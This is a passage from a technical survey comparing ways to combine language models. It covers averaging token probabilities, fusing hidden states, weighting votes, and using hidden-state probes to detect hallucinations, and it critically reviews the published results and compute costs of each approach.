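A system that samples from averaged probabilities does not have to run every model at every step. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, prove that it can pick one model at random for each token and sample from that model alone. If the system picks model m with probability w_m, the chance that it writes token y is

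Σ_m w_m p_m(y)

which is exactly the weighted average. Since this holds at every step, complete answers also have the same probabilities under both procedures.

The random version was 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than ordinary averaging. When the system switches models, the new one first has to process the tokens the others wrote since its last turn, but it can process them all at once, in about the time it takes to write one token. The method doesn't save memory, because all the models still have to stay loaded.

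The proof also shows a limit of averaging. Suppose three models give the correct answer, Canberra, probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%, and the answer is a single token. Sampling from the average is right 60% of the time, which matches picking a model at random and is worse than using the best one. Choosing the most probable token from the average is always right in this example. So for one-token answers, averaging can beat the best model on a question only if the system favors probable tokens rather than sampling directly from the average. In longer answers, different tokens can come from different models, so accuracy may be higher or lower than that of a randomly chosen model.

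The equivalence does not hold for greedy decoding. If the system picked one of these three models at random and took its top token, it would answer Canberra only two times out of three. The equivalence also does not hold for CORE, whose weights depend on every model's prediction, or for averages of hidden states.

### Averaging final hidden states

The simplest form of hidden-state fusion uses several passes through one model, for example with different wordings of a question. All passes then share the same output matrix W, which turns a final hidden state h_m into logits u_m = W h_m. For M passes, applying W to the average hidden state gives

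W × (1/M) Σ_m h_m = (1/M) Σ_m W h_m = (1/M) Σ_m u_m

so averaging the hidden states is the same as averaging the logits. This assumes that the vectors are averaged after the model's last normalization step, immediately before W.

The softmax converts logits to probabilities by p_m(y) = exp(u_m(y)) / Z_m, where Z_m is the same for every token. Exponentiating the average logit therefore multiplies the passes' probabilities together and takes the M-th root, apart from a constant:

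p(y) = Π_m p_m(y)^(1/M) / Σ_v Π_m p_m(v)^(1/M)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. Token-probability averaging uses the arithmetic mean instead.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and three passes give A probabilities of 0.98, 0.40 and 0.40. A vote over each pass's top answer returns B, two to one. The arithmetic mean gives A a probability of (0.98 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 3, or 0.59. The geometric mean is easier to calculate with odds. The three passes give A odds of 49, 0.667 and 0.667 to 1. The cube root of their product, 21.8, is 2.79, so A receives a probability of 2.79 / 3.79, or 0.74.

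The difference between the two means grows as the first pass becomes more confident:

| First pass, probability of A | Vote | Arithmetic mean, A | Geometric mean, A |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | B | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.98 | B | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.9998 | B | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The arithmetic mean can't exceed 0.60 here, however sure the first pass is, but the geometric mean has no such limit. The geometric mean therefore helps if one wording leads the model to recall a fact confidently while the others leave it guessing, but if the confident pass is wrong, it replaces a correct vote with a false answer.

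Kim and colleagues found that when rewording could correct an error of Gemma 3 12B, typically only about 5 of 30 paraphrases produced the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 40% on each of the other 25 paraphrases. A geometric mean across all 30 would choose the right answer if the model gave it more than 88% on each of the five. An arithmetic mean would only tie even if the model were completely certain on those five. But if the probability on the other 25 were only 20%, the geometric mean would require more than 99.9% on each of the five.

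Extreme confidence can also have little to do with whether an answer is right. In Bahuguna's test, for example, Qwen2.5 7B typically gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one after reasoning. In a geometric mean, one pass with odds of 100 million to one for a wrong answer would outweigh 45 passes that each gave the right answer a 60% probability. Averaging the passes before the model has reasoned might avoid this, but the model would then have less information on which to base its answer.

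### Passing a hidden state between models

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, tested a direct way of combining hidden states from earlier layers. Model A processes its prompt up to layer 26 and stops. Model B also processes its prompt up to layer 26, and the software then changes the hidden state of the prompt's last token, using a from model A and b from model B:

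- sum: a + b
- mean: (a + b) / 2
- replacement: a

Model B then computes its remaining layers and writes the answer. The transfer happens only once, and A never has to write any text.

In one test, A read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and B had to name the country that Alice was in. Both were copies of the same model. The table shows B's accuracy over 100 such questions:

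| How B receives the information | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not at all | 0% | 2% |
| Text message from A | 69% | 77% |
| Sum of hidden states | 34% | 71% |
| Mean of hidden states | 36% | 70% |
| Replacement by A's hidden state | 78% | 83% |
| B reads both prompts | 84% | 86% |

Replacement worked best, although it discards B's own vector. B still has access to its question through the hidden states of the earlier tokens. Ramesh and Li suggest that sums and means produce vectors unlike those B normally processes. The test shows that a hidden state can carry a fact between models, but A had that fact in its prompt, so there was no false belief to correct.

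Ramesh and Li then gave both models the same questions, with Llama 3.2 3B as A and Llama 3.1 8B as B, and used replacement. They compared this with a debate, in which each model revises its answer after reading the other's. They also tried a learned mapping that first translates A's hidden state into B's format. Each test used 100 examples:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B alone | Debate | Replacement | Replacement with mapping |
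|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biographies | 83.9% | 80.2% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 60% | 75% | 64% | 66% |
| High school psychology | 65% | 83% | 85% | 70% |
| Formal logic | 42% | 37% | 47% | 35% |
| College biology | 50% | 71% | 78% | 79% |
| Professional law | 20% | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Public relations | 53% | 63% | 74% | 63% |

The abstract's gain of "up to 27.0%" over debate is relative and comes from formal logic, where replacement answered 47 questions correctly and debate answered 37. Some of the improvements over single models may come from formatting. On law questions with four options, guessing would score about 25%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 20% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0%, so the single models probably often failed to answer in the required format.

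The biography score measures how many facts from a reference text appear in the model's biography. A biography with all of those facts and ten invented claims would still score 100%, so the gain from 83.9% to 84.6% doesn't show that hallucinations fell.

Passing hidden states could also make the stronger model worse. Gemma 2 9B scored 94.6% on Biographies alone but 88.1% when it received a hidden state from Gemma 2 2B. Across six pairs of models, four combinations beat both of their member models on Biographies, though three did so by one point or less.

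### Training a second model to correct the first

Instead of passing on one vector, Chen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *LLMBoost*, connect models at many layers and train each later model to correct the one before it. Their method borrows from boosting, a technique in machine learning that builds a strong predictor from a series of weaker ones. With two models, it works as follows:

1. Chen and colleagues train the first model on the task in the usual way.
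2. Both models read the question. At regular intervals, the second model adds the first model's hidden state to its own, normalizes the sum and uses it in its next attention step.
3. During training, whenever the first model predicts a wrong token, an extra penalty pushes the second model to rank the correct token above that particular wrong one.
4. To write an answer, the system adds the second model's highest logits, multiplied by a weight λ, to those of the first model.

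LLMBoost combines hidden states and predictions. For tokens among the second model's highest logits, adding the logits with λ = 1 multiplies the two models' odds. Agreement between the models therefore makes the combined system more confident, whether or not the answer is true. For example, if both models give one of two such tokens a probability of 60%, the combined system gives it 69%.

In LLMBoost, the second model can start before the first finishes. As soon as the first model completes a layer, the second can use the result in its own next layer. With two 7-billion-parameter models on two GPUs, LLMBoost took 0.075 seconds per token, compared with 0.127 for voting and 0.056 for one such model alone.

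Chen and colleagues compared groups of three models on four arithmetic tests and six tests of common sense. The table shows average accuracy:

| Models and tests | One model | Vote of three | LLMBoost, three models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 68.2% | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 77.5% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, common sense | 82.3% | 82.7% | 86.9% |

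BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is the closest of these tests to factual recall. LLMBoost scored higher than voting on it, by 0.7 points with Llama and 4.2 points with Qwen.

These comparisons don't isolate the value of sharing hidden states, because LLMBoost also trains the later models differently and adds their logits. LLMBoost was faster than a single model of the same total size, but only about as accurate. Two connected Qwen2.5 7B models scored 85.6% on common sense and 80.2% on arithmetic, while one Qwen2.5 14B model scored 85.1% and 80.1%.

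Chen and colleagues also prove that adding a model with a small enough weight reduces the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The proof assumes that the new model's corrections are, on average, closer to the remaining error than no correction would be. Experiments are needed to test whether a second model meets this assumption, and it may not if both models learned the same falsehood.

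### Mixture of Thoughts

Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Thoughts*, leave the language models unchanged and train only the connections between them. Their system chooses three of seven models for each question and lets one of them read the others' hidden states:

1. A text encoder turns the question into a vector. From this vector, a small neural network called the router computes a score for each of the seven models. The three with the highest scores take part, and the top one becomes the primary model, which writes the answer.
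2. The system divides each model's layers into eight stacks of equal size. A model with 32 layers has four in each stack.
3. At the end of each stack, every selected model has its own linear projection, a matrix that converts its hidden states into vectors of 2,048 numbers. Training teaches these projections to place all the models' vectors in a shared space.
4. The primary model combines the projected vectors through cross-attention. It compares its own vectors with those from all three models and computes a weighted mixture.
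5. A second projection converts the mixture back into the primary model's format. The system adds it to the primary model's hidden states, which then enter the next stack.

The cross-attention in the fourth step is

softmax(q kᵀ / √2048 + mask) v

Here q comes from the primary model's projected vectors, while k and v come from those of all three models. The mask prevents the model from using later tokens. Suppose each model contributes one vector and their scores before the softmax are 2, 1 and 0. The mixture contains 67% of the first vector, 24% of the second and 9% of the third, whereas a plain average would use a third of each. The softmax weights can change with every token and at every stack, so the primary model can draw on another model for one word and mostly ignore it for the next.

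The other two models don't read the primary model's states, and each continues its own answer, not the one the user receives. If the primary model begins with Sydney and another begins with Canberra, each continues from its own choice. The primary model can still attend to the other model's earlier hidden states, but the two texts may soon differ in content.

Training adjusts the router, the projections and the cross-attention, which together have about 1.5 billion parameters, or 3.4% of the total in the seven models. The main objective is to predict the next token of the correct answers. Three further objectives encourage the router to try different models and use them about equally often, and the system to produce similar answers when the router's choice of models changes slightly. Without these three objectives, the system averaged 52.4% on five tests, below the 54.6% of the best single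 model.

Fein-Ashley and colleagues trained the connections on questions from those five tests and evaluated them on held-out questions. They also used three tests that were not part of the training. The following versions show how much the exchange of hidden states contributes to accuracy:

| Version | Five tests used in training | Three other tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single model | 54.6% | 44.0% |
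| Two exchanges | 56.5% | 44.2% |
| Four exchanges | 58.3% | 45.5% |
| Eight exchanges (full system) | 60.5% | 47.9% |
| Eight stacks, no cross-attention | 58.1% | 46.3% |

The last version keeps the router and the projections but removes cross-attention, which prevents the primary model from using information from the others. Comparing it with the full system suggests that fusion added 2.5 points on the first group of tests and 1.6 on the second. Much of the improvement over the best single model therefore came from choosing a suitable model for each question and training the added layers. The version with two exchanges did worse than the one without cross-attention, perhaps because it had fewer trained projections. The training settings list only one random seed, so it is unclear how much these differences would vary between runs.

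On average, the full system also scored higher than a majority vote of all seven models, and it took much less time. But all of these tests, including those in mathematics and programming, measure accuracy rather than how often a model hallucinates. On MMLU, which depends more on factual knowledge, the system scored 63.1%, while Llama 3 8B alone scored 64.6%.

The models were also less varied than the method allows. Five were versions of Mistral 7B and two were versions of Llama 3 8B. Both families have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the experiments didn't test the method on models of different depths or widths.

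### Where fusion breaks down

Fusion can destroy information when models represent the same thing differently. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and one model represents Canberra as (1, 0) and Sydney as (0, 1), while another does the reverse. If both models produce their state for Canberra, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to both cities. A trained projection could fix this by swapping the second model's numbers before averaging.

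The experiments show this problem more clearly for tokens than for hidden states. CORE's test with altered token matches measured the damage directly. Ramesh and Li's learned mapping should have reduced mismatches between hidden states, but it raised scores on four tests and lowered them on three. They suggest that the mapping's training text resembled some tests more than others. Gemma 2 9B also performed worse when it received a hidden state from its smaller relative, but the cause is uncertain. The two models' representations may not have matched, or the smaller model may have stored less knowledge.

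Learned connections tie a system to particular models. In LLMBoost, each later model learns to correct a specific earlier one, so replacing the first model would probably require retraining the second. Chen and colleagues also avoid combining different model families because their tokens don't line up. In Mixture of Thoughts, a new model would need its own projections and a place in the router. Fein-Ashley and colleagues tested only the easier case of removing a model, and found that dropping any one of the seven without retraining reduced average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points.

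CORE needs the probabilities or logits of every model, and the methods that combine hidden states need to read or change vectors while the model runs. Companies that offer models only through a text interface don't provide this access. They could fuse their own models internally, but outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on those models. The results above for combining hidden states come from open models with at most 9 billion parameters each, and they may not hold for much larger ones.

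Averaging predictions also can't correct an error that every pass favors. If every pass gives the same wrong answer a probability above 50%, the formulas guarantee that both the arithmetic and the geometric mean will too. The trained layers in LLMBoost and Mixture of Thoughts could in principle turn several wrong predictions into a right one, but the overall accuracy scores don't show how often this happens. A useful test would select questions that every model gets wrong in every sample and count how many the fused system answers correctly.

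Finally, fusion can hide disagreement that would have served as a warning. Three passes that each give an answer 59% produce about the same average as passes that give it 98%, 40% and 40%. After a vote, the system can detect that two of the three passes preferred another answer and abstain. After fusion, it has only the combined prediction. This problem follows from the design, and none of these experiments measured how many false answers it lets through. Developers could avoid part of it by storing each model's prediction before combining them. In Mixture of Thoughts, the other two models already write their own answers, which normally go unused but could be compared with the primary model's.

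## Using hidden states to weight or check answers

A system can use hidden states without fusing them. After every sample or model finishes its answer, the hidden states behind the answers can change which one wins a vote or help decide whether to show the winner to the user.

### Similar hidden states behind the same answer

In *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) favor answers whose samples also have similar hidden states. They argue that if samples reach the same answer from very different hidden states, the reasoning behind it may be inconsistent and the answer is less likely to be right.

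The model writes 6 or 12 responses to a multiple-choice question, each with a chain of thought. The software takes one hidden state from each response, usually from a layer near the middle, just before the model writes its chosen letter. For each answer a, it computes the share of responses that gave the answer, f_a, and the average cosine similarity between their hidden states, c_a. The answer with the highest score wins:

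V_a = λ c_a + (1 − λ) f_a

With λ = 0, the method is a plain vote. Suppose seven of 12 responses say Sydney, with an average similarity of 0.70, and five say Canberra, with 0.95. A plain vote returns Sydney, but at λ = 0.5 Canberra wins with a score of 0.68 to Sydney's 0.64. In the experiments, the best values of λ averaged between about 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model and the version of the method.

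Jiang and colleagues tested two versions. One compares raw hidden states. The other first passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a hidden state into more than 10,000 features, of which only about 100 are active at a time. As a control, they replaced both with a text comparison, in which another model estimates how strongly the responses imply each other. The table shows accuracy for a plain vote and the change in percentage points when each method uses the same responses:

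| Model | Plain vote | Text comparison | Raw hidden states | Sparse features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% | +1.06 | +1.84 | +1.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.7% | +0.84 | +0.89 | +1.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.6% | +1.07 | +1.32 | +1.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.3% | +0.55 | +0.76 | +0.89 |

These averages cover only the questions on which the responses disagreed, drawn from four sets on common sense, academic subjects, medicine and sentence completion. When all responses agree, no weighting can change the result. Disputed questions made up between 27% and 82% of the questions, depending on the set, so the gain over all questions was only about 0.4 to 0.8 points. The text comparison achieved more than half of that gain without using hidden states.

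The method also had an advantage over the vote because Jiang and colleagues used half of the questions, with their correct answers, to choose λ and the layer. In some settings, the chosen values overfit that half, and the method was less accurate than the plain vote on the other half.

Similar hidden states don't necessarily indicate coherent reasoning. When two answers had almost equal support, Jiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 which group of responses reasoned more coherently. It chose the group with more similar sparse features 82% to 99% of the time, but the group with more similar raw hidden states only 45% to 73% of the time. Yet using either measure of similarity improved accuracy by about the same amount. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that a systematic error can produce similar hidden states, in which case the method would reinforce the error.

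### A confidence score for each model

When the answers come from different models, each model's own hidden states may show when that model is likely to be right. Guo (2025), in *LENS*, trains a separate confidence predictor for each model:

1. The model reads the question. At every layer, the software applies the model's final output matrix to the last token's hidden state, after normalizing it. This shows which answer the model would favor if it stopped at that layer, a technique known as the logit lens.
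2. The software collects the probabilities of the answer options from all layers in one list, f_i. For a yes-or-no question and a model with 32 layers, the list has 64 numbers.
3. A logistic regression converts the list into the estimated chance that model i is right, c_i = σ(w_i · f_i). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and w_i contains the learned weights.
4. The system returns the answer of the model with the highest c_i.

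Guo describes this as weighting the models' predictions, but the tested version gives all the weight to the most confident model. If two models choose Canberra with confidences of 0.80 and 0.75 and a third chooses Sydney with 0.85, the system returns Sydney.

The experiments used five open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral, BLOOM, GPT-J and Pythia. "Highest probability" means taking the answer to which any model gave the highest probability, without a trained predictor:

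| Test | Majority vote | Highest probability | LENS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoinFlip (tracking coin flips) | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 78.2% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 46.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 75.3% | 68.7% | 75.2% |
| SWAG (everyday situations) | 56.0% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 24.7% | 22.7% | 25.2% |

LENS scored 1.8 points higher than voting on average, and more than half of that gain came from BoolQ, the test closest to factual recall. Assuming the system always answers, LENS reduced false answers on BoolQ from 21.8% to 15.9%. On four of the six tests, LENS and voting differed by less than one point, which is 2.5 questions out of 250.

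The comparison doesn't isolate what the hidden states contribute. LENS learned from up to 250 questions with known answers for each test, while the vote used none. A predictor can gain accuracy by learning that its model is usually right, and Guo doesn't report the score of the best single model. Comparing LENS with a predictor trained only on final probabilities would have shown whether the earlier layers helped.

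### Comparing new reasoning with past successes

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, judge a response by how the hidden states changed while the model was reasoning. At every layer, they subtract the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at its end:

Δh = h_end − h_start

One method averages Δh over 10,000 correct responses to past math problems, and separately over 10,000 incorrect ones. It classifies a new response as correct or incorrect according to which average is closer to the response's Δh. To improve a vote, it ranks the responses by their distance from the average for correct responses and counts only the closest ones.

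On AIME 2024, a math competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with a vote over 64 responses and 70.0% with a vote over the 16 of those closest to the average successful response. Both votes drew on the same 64 responses, so the ranking must explain the difference. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to four more correct answers.

As a classifier, the method was less reliable at recognizing errors from a stronger model. On the same competition, it accepted 89.5% of a 4-billion-parameter model's correct responses but rejected only 51.3% of its incorrect ones. These tests measured mathematical reasoning, not hallucination.

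Other methods train a network to score the reasoning. *HSRM* (2026) describes a small model that scores each whole response from the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Scoring needs no further passes through the original model, because the hidden states already exist. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) weights votes by a probe's estimate of whether a step is correct. With 16 samples, this beat plain voting on every benchmark tested, but only with models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

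Althoubi found no such advantage for confidence-weighted voting in general. None of the 280 comparisons with a plain vote, covering seven methods, eight models and five benchmarks, showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. The weights almost never changed the winning answer, and when they did, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Small gains could have gone undetected because the correction is strict. At the usual 5% level, the strongest result would need a p-value below about 0.0002.

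### A consensus of averaged answer embeddings

Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Diffusion for Combating the Hallucination in Large Language Models*, combine several finished answers to a question into one vector. They convert the answers into embeddings and average them. A neural network trained to remove noise then adjusts the average over up to 20 steps to produce the consensus.

This differs from hidden-state fusion because every answer is complete before the averaging starts. The combined vector never influences a model's choice of the next token, so the answers can't build on one another. It also differs from Embedding-Based Agreement, which uses embeddings to select an existing answer, whereas an average may not correspond to any answer. For example, there is no true statement halfway between "Neil Armstrong is alive" and "Neil Armstrong is dead".

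On 768 questions, individual answers scored 45.2% on TruthfulQA's truthfulness measure, while the consensus scored 52.3% after five steps and 67.8% after 20. Ahn and Kim don't compare this with a majority vote or with the average before noise removal, so the source of the gain is unclear. In their two-page abstract, they also don't explain how they turn the final vector back into an answer, or whether they trained the network on separate questions.

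### Checking an answer in one pass

A probe can check a single answer without drawing further samples. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

Pr(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Applying a linear probe to a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications, which is negligible next to the billions the language model needs for each token. Training the probe normally requires many answers labeled right or wrong.

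Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid those labels by training the probe to predict semantic entropy:

1. The model answers each training question with greedy decoding, and the software stores a hidden state from the last token of either the question or the answer.
2. The model draws ten more samples at temperature 1, and the software computes their semantic entropy.
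3. The software divides the questions into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group, choosing the threshold that keeps entropies closest to their group's average. With entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3 nats, the threshold falls between 0.5 and 1.6.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the stored hidden state.

The probe requires repeated samples only for training. If it uses the hidden state at the last token of the question, the system can abstain before the model generates any text.

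Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on four sets of questions with models of up to 70 billion parameters. On question sets not used in training, their probes generally detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness. The probes did not perform as well as sampling-based methods, which require five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

Even a perfect entropy probe would miss errors that every sample repeats, just as semantic entropy does. Entropy probes don't need correctness labels, but probes trained on those labels can detect many of these errors.

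*INSIDE* (2024), another early method based on hidden states, requires several answers instead of a single pass. Its EigenScore measures how consistent the answers are in meaning by comparing their internal embeddings. To expose errors that the model repeats confidently, *INSIDE* also reduces the model's overconfidence by truncating extreme values in its internal features. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses a single pass and adds trainable vectors to the prompt, which improved detection over ordinary linear probes on data similar to the training data.

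### How hidden states change from layer to layer

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, use neither repeated samples nor a trained probe. They observed that when a model is confident, a token's hidden state tends to be stable in the early layers and then to approach its final value quickly. Their method measures both tendencies:

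1. For each token in the answer, the software computes the cosine similarity s_l between the hidden state at layer l and the one at the last layer, L.
2. It finds the layer τ at which the curve of similarities bends most sharply.
3. Stability is 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to τ. Convergence is the average rise per layer after τ.
4. The token's score is the average of stability and convergence. The software combines the scores of all tokens, giving more weight to those that receive more attention from one selected part of the model.

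Because the last layer's similarity to itself is 1, convergence simplifies to (1 − s_τ) / (L − τ). If a model has 32 layers and the curve bends at layer 24 with a similarity of 0.6, convergence is 0.4 / 8, or 0.05. With a variance of 0.02, stability is 0.98 and the token's score is 0.515. Higher scores indicate more confidence.

The table shows AUROC for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

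| Test | Semantic entropy | Full method | Stability alone | Convergence alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoQA | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NewsQA | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SQuAD | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The full method beat semantic entropy in all 24 combinations of model and question set, by 0.02 to 0.09. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions in CoQA, NewsQA and SQuAD are about a given passage, so they mainly test reading comprehension. Only Natural Questions is commonly used to test factual recall.

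On CoQA and NewsQA, each component alone was close to guessing, yet their average worked well. This could happen if random variation in one cancels variation in the other, but Bu and colleagues don't investigate this and only call the two complementary.

On some question sets with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Bu and colleagues' method took about one hour, compared with about 25 for the sampling method. Generating five answers per question explains only a fivefold difference. Bu and colleagues attribute the rest to other processing in the comparison script, which a better implementation might shorten.

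*D-Score* (2026) proposes another single-pass score that needs no trained classifier. The score is based on the shape of the path that hidden states take through the model. The paper defines a hallucination as an unsupported claim that the model internally represents as doubtful. This definition excludes false claims that the model represents as true, although they would mislead a user just as much.

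### Combining several detectors

If different layers contain different signs of an error, several probes might detect more than a single probe would. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) test this in *EnsemHalDet* with models that answer questions about images. They average each layer's hidden states over all tokens in the answer and compress the average into fewer numbers. They train one logistic regression for each layer, select up to ten that work well together, and train a final logistic regression to combine their outputs. They do the same with attention heads, the parallel parts of a model's attention step.

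The table compares the best single layer with the combination, using AUROC. CRAG-MM contains factual questions about photographs, and MMMU-Pro contains academic questions with images:

| Model | CRAG-MM, one layer | CRAG-MM, combined | MMMU-Pro, one layer | MMMU-Pro, combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.737 | 0.762 |
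| Pixtral 12B | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.826 |

On CRAG-MM, combining layers made almost no difference. The gains on MMMU-Pro were larger, but scores there varied by about 0.02 to 0.06 between runs, and each test set had only about 173 questions. Combining attention heads helped more because the individual heads were weaker. It raised AUROC on CRAG-MM by 0.03 to 0.06. Compressing the hidden states mattered more than combining them. Without compression, the best single layer for Llama scored 0.755 on CRAG-MM instead of 0.857.

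Checking an answer in one pass also takes extra time. Extracting the hidden states from every layer raised the time to generate an answer from 2.5 to 4.6 seconds. The detectors themselves took less than a millisecond.

### False answers and withheld answers in a competition

Some of the same researchers had already used such detectors to withhold answers. *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025) describes their fifth-place entry in a competition based on CRAG-MM. A correct answer scored 1, a false one −1, and "I don't know" 0. The team left Llama 3.2 11B Vision unchanged and averaged the outputs of several probes. If the average suggested a hallucination, the system replied "I don't know".

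The table shows results for single questions. The score is the number of points per 100 questions:

| Version | Correct | False | Withheld | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 20.7% | 73.5% | 5.8% | −52.8 |
| Hidden states | 9.9% | 8.9% | 81.2% | 1.0 |
| Hidden states and attention heads | 8.2% | 4.5% | 87.3% | 3.6 |
| Token probabilities | 6.4% | 8.9% | 84.8% | −2.5 |

The hidden-state filter removed six false answers for every correct one it lost, while withholding answers at random would have removed 3.6. The filter based on token probabilities let through the same share of false answers but kept only 6.4% correct, compared with 9.9% for the hidden-state filter. Comparing the two filters is a fairer measure of what hidden states add than the fall in false answers from 73.5%, although the hidden-state probes had the benefit of labeled answers.

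Nakamizo and colleagues chose the filter's threshold to maximize the score on the public test questions, but it also worked on the competition's private ones, with 8.8% correct and 5.2% false answers on the first task. The final entry scored only 3.6 points higher than a system that always said "I don't know", which would have scored zero. If each false answer had subtracted two points instead of one, the entry would have scored slightly below zero.

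### Probes on unfamiliar data

Private questions from the same competition are an easy test because they resemble the training data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test by training detectors on RAGTruth, a set of labeled responses based on supplied material, and evaluating them on SQuAD. For Llama 2 7B, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD. The other four detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, also close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

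Even the score on RAGTruth was partly misleading. The dataset's responses come from three tasks: answering questions, summarizing texts and describing structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the data descriptions, but in only 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Flagging every data description and nothing else gave an AUROC of 0.712, almost the same as a semantic entropy probe's 0.714. Dubanowska and colleagues also showed that a probe could identify the data task perfectly from hidden states. Within each task, their linear probe scored only 0.64 to 0.69.

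Transfer worked better for Tan and colleagues, whose probes still did fairly well when moved between trivia and science questions. Both of those sets contained short factual questions graded the same way, whereas moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD changed both the material and how the answers were labeled.

Most of these methods also need access to the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this by running the finished text through an open "observer" model and using that model's hidden states, much as a cross-model probe uses its verifier's. Each probe works with only one observer, so switching observers requires fitting a new probe on newly extracted hidden states. The extraction takes less than an hour per model on one A100 graphics processor.

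This approach was also trained and tested on RAGTruth, where the probe's overall F1 was 0.76 but fell to 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their responses. Some decline is unavoidable when false answers are rare. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false answers and 20% of correct ones. Its F1 is 0.80 if half of all answers are false but 0.44 if only a tenth are, because the share of its flags that are right falls from 80% to 31%. At the lower rate, a system that withheld every flagged answer would lose more than two correct answers for each false one.

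## Cost and accuracy compared

A probe can check an answer with little extra computation, but voting and fusion both multiply the computation needed to answer. Voting generates several answers, while fusion runs several models for every token of a single answer. Whether voting or fusion needs less computation depends on the length of the prompt, the number of samples and how much the hardware can run in parallel.

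### What each approach spends

A model can process a 1,000-token prompt in one forward pass, or run through all its layers, but a 300-token answer needs a separate pass for each token. In every attention step, the model computes two vectors per token, called a key and a value. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how software stores these vectors in a cache, since later tokens don't change them. Twenty samples from one model can therefore share a single processed prompt.

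The table compares four ways of answering. It counts a token once for every model that processes it:

| | One answer | 20 samples from one model | One answer from each of three models | Three models, fused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt tokens processed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Answer tokens processed | 300 | 6,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Steps, all in parallel | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Steps, one after another | 300 | 6,000 | 900 | 900 |
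| Sets of weights in memory | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 |

If all the models are the same size, the 20 samples take 7,000 token computations and fusion takes 3,900. Fusing three models takes about as much computation as drawing nine or ten samples from one model, because each of the three has to process the prompt. With a very short prompt, it would take about as much as drawing three samples. Voting over one answer from each of the three models takes as much computation as fusing them, apart from the combining step.

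Fusion needs more memory than majority voting because all its models must be loaded at once. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, so three take up 48 GB. Extra samples from one model only enlarge its cache. A model with 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each stores about 0.5 MB per token, or 3.7 GB for all 20 samples if they share one copy of the prompt. If every sample kept its own copy, the cache would grow to 13.6 GB. Many newer models store smaller keys and values, so they need less cache.

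Independent samples can run in parallel, so with enough hardware the user waits only for the longest one. Fusion has to wait for the slowest model at every token.

Unlike voting, most hidden-state fusion methods need access to the model's weights, and the more elaborate ones also need training. Mixture of Thoughts, for example, took 50 training passes through the data. Developers do this training only once, so the extra computation matters less for a system that answers millions of questions.

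### Mixture of Thoughts and voting

The closest published comparison of voting and hidden-state fusion is by Fein-Ashley and colleagues. They tested Mixture of Thoughts against a majority vote of all seven of its models and against several systems that choose models without fusing them.

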